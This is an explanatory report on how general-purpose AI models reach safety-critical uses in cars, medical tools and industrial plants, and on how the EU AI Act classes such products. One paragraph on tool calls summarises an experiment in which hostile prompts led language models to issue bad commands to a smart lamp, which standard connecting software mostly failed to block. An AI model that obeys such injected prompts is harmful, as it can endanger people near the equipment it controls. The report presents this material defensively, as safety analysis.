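# How general-purpose AI models reach safety-critical uses through other companies' products

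## The three parties and what makes a use safety-critical

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is software that one company trains on very broad data and that other companies can use for many different tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The company that trains the model often has no part in making the products that use it. A carmaker may use it for voice controls, a medical software firm may use it to suggest a diagnosis, and an engineering firm may connect it to the control room of a chemical plant. If the software gets something wrong, people can get hurt, and several organisations will have contributed to the mistake.

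The model provider trains the model and supplies it by remote access or as downloadable files. The integrator builds it into a product or service and sells the result. The operator uses that product, and may be a driver, a hospital or the company that runs a plant. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. The provider of an AI system is usually the integrator, and the deployer is the professional operator. Some legal scholars instead use "deployer" for the integrator.

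### Software with a task and software without one

Until a few years ago, regulators mostly dealt with AI that did one job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers make such a system by collecting examples of the inputs the system will receive, each paired with the right answer, and training it to reproduce the answers. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a position paper from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of technology, mentions one program that finds signs of skin cancer in images and another that finds potholes. Testing such a program is straightforward in principle. The developer keeps some of the examples out of training, runs the finished system on them and counts the errors. An outsider with the same examples can repeat the test.

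A general-purpose model starts without such a task. For a language model, developers hide words at random in an enormous body of text and train the model to fill them in. This is called self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers. The model forms an internal representation of words and how they relate, which is useful for many tasks that nobody trained it for. A second company can then train the model a little further on its own data, which is called fine-tuning. It can do this without knowing how the first company built the model, and the first company may not know about the fine-tuning or its purpose.

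How general a model is depends on how many tasks it performs, regardless of how many places use it. Engler and Renda (2022) point out in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that a face-recognition program still performs a single task when both the police and a shop use it.

Generality makes testing harder. Evaluators fall back on testing broad abilities such as reasoning, usually with sets of questions, but Wang and colleagues call the relationship between these abilities and performance on particular real tasks "often quite tenuous". Fine-tuning or different instructions can also change how the same model behaves. They conclude that tests for harm are only very informative when they cover the model and the application together. This is hard to dispute for uses such as braking or drug dosing, but some dangers, such as knowledge of chemical weapons, are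 in the model itself, and testing the model alone is useful for those.

### From the model provider to the operator

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads patient records and advises doctors on treatment. A model provider trained the underlying model. A medical-device company, the integrator, combined it with other software and decided what the tool is for. The hospital decides which doctors use it and whether anyone checks its advice. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses a similar case.

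The chain often has more links than this. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft host models from many providers, and the integrator may rent access from them. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that the integrator then has a contract with the cloud company and perhaps none with the company that trained the model. A specialist firm may also have fine-tuned the model on medical texts, or the integrator may have done so itself and may thereby have become the provider of a new model. The tool may also look up documents while it works, and these can change every day after training has finished.

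Schnurr's most complicated case is the AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision and calls on outside services, such as a search engine. The owner of such a service may not know that a strictly regulated product relies on it, because the connection forms only while the product is running.

Control and knowledge are therefore spread unevenly along the chain:

| Party | What it controls | What it knows best | What it often cannot see |
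|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Design, training data, built-in safeguards | Limits and failures found in its own tests | Which products contain the model, and what they do with it |
| Fine-tuner | The additional training data and goals | Its own changes | How the original model came about |
| Integrator | The product's purpose, the surrounding software and hardware, the instructions | How the product is meant to work | The inside of the model |
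| Operator | Who uses the product, on what inputs, with what human checks | The real conditions of use | Weaknesses that companies further up the chain have found |

How much an integrator can learn about a model depends a good deal on how the model is supplied. Engler and Renda explain that an integrator with remote access can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot examine the model, and that price or a cap on requests may limit how many inputs it can send. An integrator that has the model file can examine the model much more thoroughly and retrain it, but still has no say over the original training. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on language models in cars, makes this point from an engineering perspective, noting that many of the unsolved problems arise in the model, where the companies that build on it have minimal control.

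*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped to fund, finds that nobody in the chain has a complete picture of the system. A risk can stay hidden from the operator because companies keep what they know confidential, because the company that created the risk has not noticed it, or because the risk comes from two parts working together and appears only in use. Better disclosure would help against confidentiality, but it would do little about risks that arise from the combination, since there may be nothing to disclose before the product is in use.

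The model provider still has influence over how its model is used. Wang and colleagues stress that model providers are few, keep access to the core of the system and have great market power. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, adds that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another. An integrator may therefore have little bargaining power when it wants more information from its provider.

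### Safety-critical uses, safety functions and functional safety

A use is safety-critical if a wrong, late or missing output can injure or kill someone or cause serious damage. Examples include software that steers a car, recommends a drug dose in a hospital, or sets the pressure in a chemical reactor.

A safety function is narrower than a safety-critical use, because its whole purpose is to prevent or reduce harm. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines it as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Anti-lock braking in a car is one example. Others might be the system that controls the dose from a radiotherapy machine and the emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. Steering is not a safety function, because it exists to take the car where the driver wants to go, although its failure can be just as deadly. A general-purpose model can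 therefore have a safety-critical use without performing a safety function, and this difference affects how the law classes the product.

Functional safety is the engineering discipline concerned with whether such functions work when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (2004), which publishes the field's basic international standard, IEC 61508, defines it in a guide as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A sensor that cuts the power to a plant's electric motor before it overheats is an example of functional safety. Thick insulation against the same heat also protects people, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input. For the car, functional safety concerns whether the anti-lock system reacts properly when a wheel locks, and for the radiotherapy machine, whether the beam stops at the right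 dose.

The guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Engineers first study the hazard and decide what the safety function must do. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The engineers then assess the risk, which depends on how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover. From this they decide how reliable the function must be, using the standard's grades. The required reliability applies to everything the function needs, from the switch on the cover to the brake.

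According to the guide, nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and the environment in which it works. The provider of a general-purpose model sees neither, so it cannot determine whether a product built on its model is safe. The guide's list of safety-related systems also includes decision-support tools whose errors affect safety, so a product can be safety-related even if a person makes the final decision.

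### Why safety law starts from a finished product

Product safety law developed around the same idea. What a product must withstand depends on its use, and the company that sells the finished product decides that use and can test the result. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) illustrates this with geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer has to follow one European standard when it sells the fabric for roads and another when it sells it for dams, even though the fabric may be identical. Lawyers call the stated use the product's intended purpose, and the AI Act adopted this concept. Under the Act, the intended purpose helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk, the class with the strict requirements, and what the maker has to test.

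The Machinery Regulation has a category for unfinished products called "partly completed machinery", meaning an assembly that cannot yet perform a specific application and whose only purpose is to become part of a machine. Its maker must meet the relevant safety requirements, supply assembly instructions and sign a declaration assuming responsibility for compliance. A general-purpose model resembles such an assembly, but its provider knows less about the final use. The maker of partly completed machinery knows that it will end up in a machine and can usually say which hazards are relevant. A language model's provider may never learn which customers use it to write advertisements and which use it to write treatment plans. The usual arrangement, in which the party that knows the use also examines the product, therefore does not work here.

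### How the problem came to attention

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, did not mention general-purpose models. Engler and Renda explained that, as a result, a model without an intended purpose could not be high-risk, and a company that fine-tuned it for a high-risk use would probably become the responsible provider. The original developer would almost always avoid responsibility. In November 2021, Slovenia, then chair of the Council of the EU (which represents member governments), proposed a text that made this explicit.

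The Future of Life Institute objected in May 2022 that this would leave the whole burden on companies downstream, many of them small European firms that could not understand the full risks of mainly American models. It wanted an independent check of the models themselves. In the same month France, which then held the Council presidency, proposed applying several high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk products. Engler and Renda expected this to cover practically all general-purpose systems, since almost any of them might be used that way. The exceptions would be systems from smaller companies and from providers that had expressly excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. Engler and Renda's study was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, but its advice was milder. It suggested soft commitments for model providers, and rules to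 discourage the use of remotely accessed models in high-risk products, so that companies would not sell systems they could not fully observe.

The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), its December negotiating position, would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI but left a later act to specify how. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT, and Boine and Rolnick date policymakers' recognition of the gap to that release. In April 2023, researchers led by the AI Now Institute and others published a brief opposing an exemption for the original developers and calling for regulation "throughout the product cycle, not just at the application layer" (quoted in Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI*, 2023). The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gave model providers their own duties, chiefly to document the model and inform the companies that build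 on it, with further duties for the most powerful models.

Since then the debate has moved from whether to include model providers to how to divide the work. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) proposes giving each task to whoever has the information and ability to do it, or has substantially more of them than others in the chain. Teichmann's approach is similar but adds foreseeability and benefit as criteria. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses than the model as such, because they expect rules for the model to be broad but shallow. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, while taking account of what the other parties contributed to the risk. Schnurr warns that if duties to share information are too vague or too heavy, suppliers may withhold their models from fields such as medical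 treatment.

Dividing tasks by knowledge is sensible when somebody has the knowledge, but nobody may know about risks that arise only when the parts are combined until after an accident. EU law now partly addresses this problem. Under the AI Act as amended by the Digital Omnibus, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes its legal provider. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the original provider must then cooperate with that company.

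When a car, a treatment tool or a plant controller contains a general-purpose model, the practical questions are which of the three parties must show that the whole product is safe and, separately, which must pay if it is not. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model of one provider that supplies several competing firms. It assumes that only those firms bear the costs of safety failures, because the provider does not fully control how they use its AI model. This assumption reflects how hard it is to hold the provider responsible, but it is not evidence of what a court would decide.

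## Five technical routes from a general-purpose model to a safety function

A general-purpose model can affect a machine or a patient in five ways. It can control the machine directly, call software tools that control it, advise the person in charge, write the control program, or help engineers train a smaller model to control the machine. These routes differ in who could catch a mistake before it causes harm, and in whether someone examining the finished product could tell which general-purpose model was involved.

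ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives functional safety engineers a rough classification of AI by "usage level". Level A covers AI that works inside a safety-related system while it runs. Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing the system. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. Level D covers AI that is separated enough from the safety function that it cannot affect it. The report is non-binding guidance, as the testing company Nemko points out. Because the level depends on the model's place in the system, the same model can be at level A in one product and level D in another.

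### Direct control

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that plans a car's path. The model gets information about the road only from sentences that separate perception software produces from sensor data. These give, for example, an adult's position as 1.2 metres to the left and 6.8 metres ahead, and where that person will probably be next. The model also receives the car's speed, its path over the last two seconds and a goal such as turning right. It writes a short explanation, a driving decision and six pairs of coordinates for the car's planned position at each half-second over the next three seconds. In a working vehicle, conventional software would then convert the coordinates into steering and braking.

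The team started from Qwen3-8B, a language model with open weights, and fine-tuned it on recorded driving. They considered this necessary because an unmodified model would not reliably write coordinates in a form that other software can read. The fine-tuned model was still too large for a typical car computer, so they used it as a "teacher" for a model about one-fifth the size. This technique is known as distillation. The small "student" model writes a plan one token (a digit or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step the training compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token. For a plan of N tokens, the training reduces the average difference

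(1/N) × Σ D(Tₙ, Sₙ),

where Tₙ and Sₙ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at step n and D measures how far apart they are. The student thereby learns that a 3 or a 4 would both be reasonable in a certain position while a 9 would not. Half of the training uses plans that the student wrote itself, because it has to learn to continue from its own mistakes. If it writes 12 instead of 1 early on, the remaining coordinates have to fit a car that is moving at the wrong speed.

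The student performed nearly as well as its teacher on 5,119 recorded scenes. These tests compare each plan with what a human driver did, so the student's plans never affected what happened next in a scene.

Distillation can also reduce delay. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *RT-VLA*, worked with a driving model that took 1,544 milliseconds to process each camera image and comment on it, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres. Their student took 34 milliseconds, or half a metre, and drove about as well in a simulator. Most of the gain came from removing language from the driving loop. The student reached this speed with its language part switched off and took 196 milliseconds with it on, while an existing version of the larger model without language took only 41. The student can still explain a manoeuvre afterwards, but an accident investigator should treat the explanation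 as a later description, since the car did not use it to decide.

A human has little chance to correct a model used this way, because the plan may cover only three seconds, or 6.4 seconds in a model from NVIDIA, and the vehicle keeps replacing it. A person who does step in may make things worse. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road cannot understand why the car is driving so carefully, and takes over. The more realistic protection is an independent guard, a separate system that checks the model's commands and blocks dangerous ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths its driving model generates.

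A reviewer who can open the model file in the product can usually tell which model a fine-tuned one came from, because it keeps the original's structure and vocabulary. This is harder after distillation. The small planner in Afsharrad and colleagues' work is a Qwen model, so a reviewer could identify its family, but could not tell from the file that it was distilled from a larger model.

### Tool calls

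An assistant can also act on the physical world through tools, small pieces of conventional software that each do one thing, such as setting a temperature. The model receives a request in ordinary language, selects a tool and fills in the values. The tool then sends the command.

In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), language models operated a machine in this way over OPC UA, a common industrial communication standard. They carried out 90 to 98 per cent of commands correctly, depending on the model. Most errors involved a missing minus sign, which turns a decrease into an increase. In three cases a model executed tools twice. One model was told to adjust the motor speed *to* 30 and changed it *by* 30. All of these mistakes produce well-formed commands, so software that checks only the format would let them through. The largest model did no better than its smaller versions,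 which suggests that a more capable model is not enough and that the design of the tools matters. The basic design did not include human approval, although the paper mentions it as a possible addition.

The connecting software often checks very little. *Device Context Protocol* (2026) describes an experiment in which five language models controlled a smart lamp while researchers sent them prompts designed to cause bad commands. The researchers counted how many of the resulting tool calls the software refused before they reached the lamp. Protocols in the widely used Model Context Protocol family stopped two of the calls, about 1 per cent. The paper proposes a competing protocol, and hostile prompts are not typical use, but the result shows that a standard connection does not replace a separate safety check. One of the paper's proposals is a dry run, in which the device reports what a command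 would do without carrying it out.

Other designs restrict the model more tightly. The care-home robot in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions, and the system checks each choice as it runs. The agent in *EAA* (2026) operates scientific instruments through tools that reject motor positions outside set limits and return an error. The agent then tries again. Users can also require approval before any tool runs, and tools that execute code require it by default.

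Limits of this kind protect the equipment from extreme values, but a value within them can still be dangerous. Opening a valve halfway may normally be harmless but cause a spill when the tank behind it is full. A useful guard therefore has to check the state of the plant as well as the command. In functional safety terms, an assistant like this would often be at level C even if it has no access to the safety system, because its commands can change how often the emergency shutdown has to activate.

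The model is easier to identify on this route than on most others, because the product must contain a list of tools and either the model itself or the address of the service that runs it. However, the address may not show the exact version, and a provider can change a hosted model later.

### Advice to a person

In a treatment tool or an alarm assistant, the model uses records or measurements to make a recommendation, and a person decides whether to act on it. That person is the patient's only safeguard unless the product has others. Most of the evidence on how well people check such output comes from medicine.

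Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations to medical literature. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. With the model's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

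The citations played a large part in this. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. When physicians judged that no citation supported the model, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read the citation generously. Even so, the result casts doubt on the common idea that showing sources is enough for people to catch errors.

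Training does not reliably prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The effect on a physician who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger than this average, because half of the cases had no planted error and only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show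 whether the course helped.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the experiment with the largest effects, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. No real patient depended on the answers, and the error rate was far higher than in clinical use, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

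People also miss things that a system fails to flag. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. This kind of error is hard to prevent by warning people about bad advice, because they have no advice to question.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much lower rate among pathology experts, who gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. But they changed their minds to agree with the AI only 67 times, so more than half of those changes were for the worse. These harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, although the resulting errors seemed to be larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people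 checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. An integrator therefore weakens the human check if its product requires one click to accept a suggestion and five to reject it, whatever instructions it gives users.

AI assistance also has clear benefits. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also covers, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The system marked suspicious places in images. Sánchez suggests that such marks help because a radiologist can check them quickly, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. No trial has tested this explanation, but it seems plausible. If it is right, advice from general-purpose models would be harder to supervise than advice from specialised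 detectors.

For general-purpose models the results are more mixed. In a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 barely changed diagnostic scores (76 per cent, against 74 without it), while the model alone scored 92. Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, but *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI support did improve diagnosis. It also cites an earlier trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. Physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of these trials. The human check exists for the rare case where the model is wrong, and a physician who follows a good model will do well on average but offer little protection in that case.

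*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies used written cases. Physicians may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in actual practice, could not distinguish physicians' notes from consultations with a chatbot's assistance from those without it. This is good evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot, but it does not show whether they would have noticed a serious error.

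Engineers in industrial plants usually avoid relying on the human alone. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that shows operators how leaking hydrogen is likely to spread, while a separate conventional system handles the emergency shutdown. The designers place the AI at level D because the shutdown is separate. Level C seems at least as defensible, because an operator who trusts a wrong prediction may do something that makes the shutdown necessary. Either way, the shutdown system can protect the plant even if nobody notices the error, and hospitals often have nothing comparable.

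An advisory product's technical documents normally name the model or service behind it, but the record of an individual decision may not. That can make it difficult to establish later what the person saw.

### Generated control code

Engineers can also use a model to write or configure the control program without including the model in the product. The model receives a description of what the machine should do and produces code or settings, such as the pressure at which an alarm sounds. The IEC guide's example machine has a blade that must stop within one second after someone lifts the cover. A model could write the program that reads the switch, cuts the power and applies the brake. If the model sets a delay in the wrong unit, the program may look fine but stop the blade too late.

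Several steps separate this output from the physical effect. An engineer can read the code, simulate it and test it on the machine before anyone works near the blade, and usually has time to do so. The code also stays the same until somebody changes it, so test results remain meaningful, an advantage over a model that generates a new answer each time. But an error that passes the tests goes into every machine with that program. Once the machine is running, the operator has no more time to react than with any other faulty program.

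The ISO/IEC report classifies this use as level B and calls for appropriate safety requirements here as well as for AI inside the running system. But the finished code does not reliably show its origin. Unless the integrator has recorded which tools its engineers used, a reviewer would see an ordinary program and have no reason to ask about a model.

### Models used only in development

A general-purpose model can shape a product even more thoroughly through the product's training. Integrators use large models to label recordings, generate rare traffic situations for a simulator, and evaluate and teach smaller models. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes the company's own driving models as cloud-side teachers not meant to run in the vehicle. NVIDIA says automatic labelling can shorten the work from months to days.

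Here the large model (the teacher) produces training data for a smaller model (the student), which acts on the physical world. *WPT* (2025), for example, removes both the teacher and the simulated world after training and keeps only a compact driving model. In Huang and colleagues' study, the teacher used InternVL-2 and Qwen2, while the student used a different image component and smaller language modules. Distillation raised the student's driving score from 34 to 85, almost the same as the teacher's. About 60 per cent of the student's score thus depended on a model whose components were not in the product.

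Mistakes can pass from the large model to the student in the same way. If the large model regularly overlooks wheelchairs at the edge of the road, its labels will teach the student to overlook them too. Testing should catch this, but it may not if the same large model also generates the test situations and judges the results. Waymo bases its driving model, simulator and evaluation system on one foundation model. It presents this as a strength because improvements spread to all three, but blind spots might spread as well. Data from real roads and the separate onboard check reduce this risk, though an integrator without Waymo's driving data would have less protection.

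A company can train a student model on a teacher model's labels and comply fully with the teacher's licence without naming the teacher anywhere. NVIDIA, for example, distributes its latest driving model under OpenMDW-1.1, a licence for open AI models. Anyone who passes on the model, including a fine-tuned version, must keep the licence text and notices, but *For Approval*, the request to recognise the licence as open source, states that outputs are unrestricted. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, says that under the previous version of the licence, the duty to credit the model does not extend to outputs.

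In this route, the teacher belongs to usage level B because it is used only in development, while a student that performs a safety function belongs to level A. A reviewer who looks only at the finished product will assess the student and may never learn about the teacher.

### How a use changes without a new product

A product can move from one of these routes to another after it goes on sale. Suppose a voice assistant in a car at first answers questions about the manual. A software update lets it control the seat heating, and a later one lets it set the speed of the cruise control. A misheard number can now cause a crash, even if the model is the same.

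*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses "systems gain" for abilities that a model acquires through tools or specialised fine-tuning, and "embodiment gain" for those it acquires through a connection to sensors and motors. It argues that model providers cannot predict all such uses when they test a model before release. The integrator is better placed to predict them, since it decides what the update permits, but it may regard the change as small. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) recalls the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after the manufacturer had updated the control software without adequate review. That was conventional software in a strictly regulated industry. The habit of examining the whole system is weaker in AI, and a survey cited in the paper found that 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI target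 the model and only 3 per cent target the full system.

The operator can change the use too. Where approval is a setting, as in *EAA*, somebody can switch it off because it slows down the work. More often the approval remains, but people stop giving it much thought. Staff cuts can speed this up. If a hospital responds to a 44 per cent fall in reading workload by employing fewer radiologists, those who remain lose the time for careful checking, although the product and its instructions are unchanged. Skills may decline as well. Sánchez discusses a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. They found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of those done before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4 per cent of those done in the months afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, switching the AI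 off in an emergency would not restore the earlier level of safety.

Pilots can also become routine without anyone deciding that the evidence is sufficient. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a commercial model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not have worked out these error rates from seeing one patient at a time. The model was specialised, but a general-purpose model that spreads from department to department would be no easier to judge from individual cases.

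These changes are hard to handle under rules that examine a product once, before sale. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes systems have clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks. The usage levels have an advantage here because they follow the AI's role, so a new control permission or the loss of a real human check would be a reason to reclassify the system. Someone still has to notice the change, and often the operator is the only one who can.

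### The routes compared

The times below assume that no independent guard is present.

| Route | Directness of control | Time for a human to intervene | Would a reviewer of the finished product learn which model was used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Very direct: the output becomes movement through conventional control software | From a fraction of a second to a few seconds | Usually, if the reviewer can open the model file; a distilled model may show only its own family |
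| Tool calls | Direct, within what the tools permit | Almost none, unless the product requires approval for each command | Yes in most cases, though perhaps not the exact version |
| Advice to a person | Indirect: a person has to act | From seconds in an emergency to days for a treatment plan | Yes in most cases, though the record of a single decision may not mention it |
| Generated control code | Indirect: the code acts without the model | Hours to weeks before installation, very little once the machine runs | No, unless the integrator recorded its development tools |
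| Models used only in development | Indirect for the large model, often very direct for the smaller one | Weeks or months before release, then as little as with direct control | No, unless the training records name the model |

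## How the EU AI Act decides whether a product with a model inside is high-risk

According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities and AI systems, including products that companies build with these models, according to the risks they pose. Only systems, such as a treatment tool or the door control of a lift, can be high-risk, because a model on its own has not yet been given a use.

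The Act puts the most capable models in a separate tier for "systemic risk". The Commission's AI Office has enforced the rules for model providers since 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the content they trained on. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

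A model's place in the systemic-risk tier does not indicate whether a product containing it is high-risk. An advertising agency may use a systemic-risk model to write slogans, which endanger no one. The small driving model that Afsharrad and colleagues distilled from Qwen is almost certainly below the tier, but it could steer a car.

If one company makes both a model and a system based on it, the AI Office normally supervises both. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves national authorities to supervise systems related to products covered by the safety laws in the Act's Annex I. If a model provider sold a medical device based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the device. The amendment also lists codes for the types of AI system that an independent testing body is competent to assess.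 One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, so lawmakers evidently expected some products with these systems to go through the high-risk procedure.

### The two conditions

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including some in critical infrastructure. The other way is through product safety law, and the wording is on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. Two conditions must both hold:

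- The provider intends the AI system as a safety component of a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or the system is itself such a product.
- That law requires a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an independent body, before the product goes on sale.

Annex I lists laws on products including toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, machinery, vehicles and aircraft. The list is exhaustive, so a product that none of these laws covers cannot become high-risk through Annex I, however dangerous it is. A general office assistant that a plant engineer consults about valve settings is probably not covered.

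The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on this test. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably start from them. They also predate the July amendments, although some of the July text matches them almost word for word. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covered the Commission's latest work on the Act on 24 November, did not mention final guidelines.

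### AI systems and their intended purpose

Either condition matters only if the product contains an AI system. The Act defines this as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A product in which a general-purpose model controls a machine, calls tools or gives advice easily meets this definition.

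If a model writes control code that only follows fixed rules, such as a program that stops a machine's blade, the code is probably not an AI system, because it infers nothing. In that case, the AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover it, even if the model made a mistake that leaves the blade running. The ordinary rules for the machine still apply. When a large teacher model is distilled into a small student model inside a product, the student is clearly an AI system, but no one assesses the teacher as part of the product.

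The next step is to identify the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use intended by the system's provider, usually the integrator, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. If an integrator builds a treatment tool on a model whose usage policy forbids medical use, the tool still has a medical purpose. The integrator may be in breach of contract, but that does not change the product's class.

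Usage policies matter more when the model provider itself sells a general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant that businesses can connect to their own equipment. Under the European Commission's draft, a line in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses does not keep the system out of the high-risk class if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. Limits on use must be concrete and consistent across all the provider's material. For example, a provider whose terms rule out safety-critical uses could not rely on those terms if its website showed the assistant running a chemical reactor.

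The Commission's draft goes further by treating high-risk uses as intended when a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Read literally, this could make many ordinary chat assistants high-risk. It is also hard to reconcile with the Act, which bases intended purpose on the provider's statements and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside that purpose. A court might not accept this part of the Commission's reading.

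The dispute matters less than it seems for cars, medical devices and machines. A chat assistant becomes a component of a lift only when somebody installs it in one. Under Article 25, a company that gives an existing system a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties, so the company that installs the assistant then has to classify the lift.

### Safety components

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. A component also qualifies if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of people or property. This definition is independent of the ones in product law, so a part that is not a safety component under the rules for lifts may still be one under the AI Act.

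The provider largely controls the outcome of the safety-function test, because it decides what the system is for. The European Commission's draft lists a broad range of safety functions, including stopping a machine when something dangerous happens, supervising another safety system, and detecting when safety-related parts need maintenance. An assistant that reads sensor logs and tells a technician when a lift's brakes are worn could therefore have a safety function, even though the technician does the repair.

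The provider's description of the product matters much less under the failure limb. Under the draft, providers should look at the system's architecture and what happens when it fails. Failure can mean a wrong answer, no answer, a late answer or performance that drifts over time, all of which are familiar problems with general-purpose models. Endangerment means an increase in hazard, for example when the product enters an unsafe state or a protective response does not happen. Serious psychological harm counts, but financial loss and inconvenience do not.

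An integrator that cannot see inside its model can still apply much of this test. It can assume that the model will at some point produce the worst command the product would accept, whatever the reason, and work out what the product would then do. The missing knowledge matters more when the integrator judges likelihood, because the draft also requires the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility.

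The Commission's examples show how the two limbs work:

| AI system | Purpose the provider might state | What a failure could do | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Preventing injury | Let the robot hit someone | Yes, because of its purpose |
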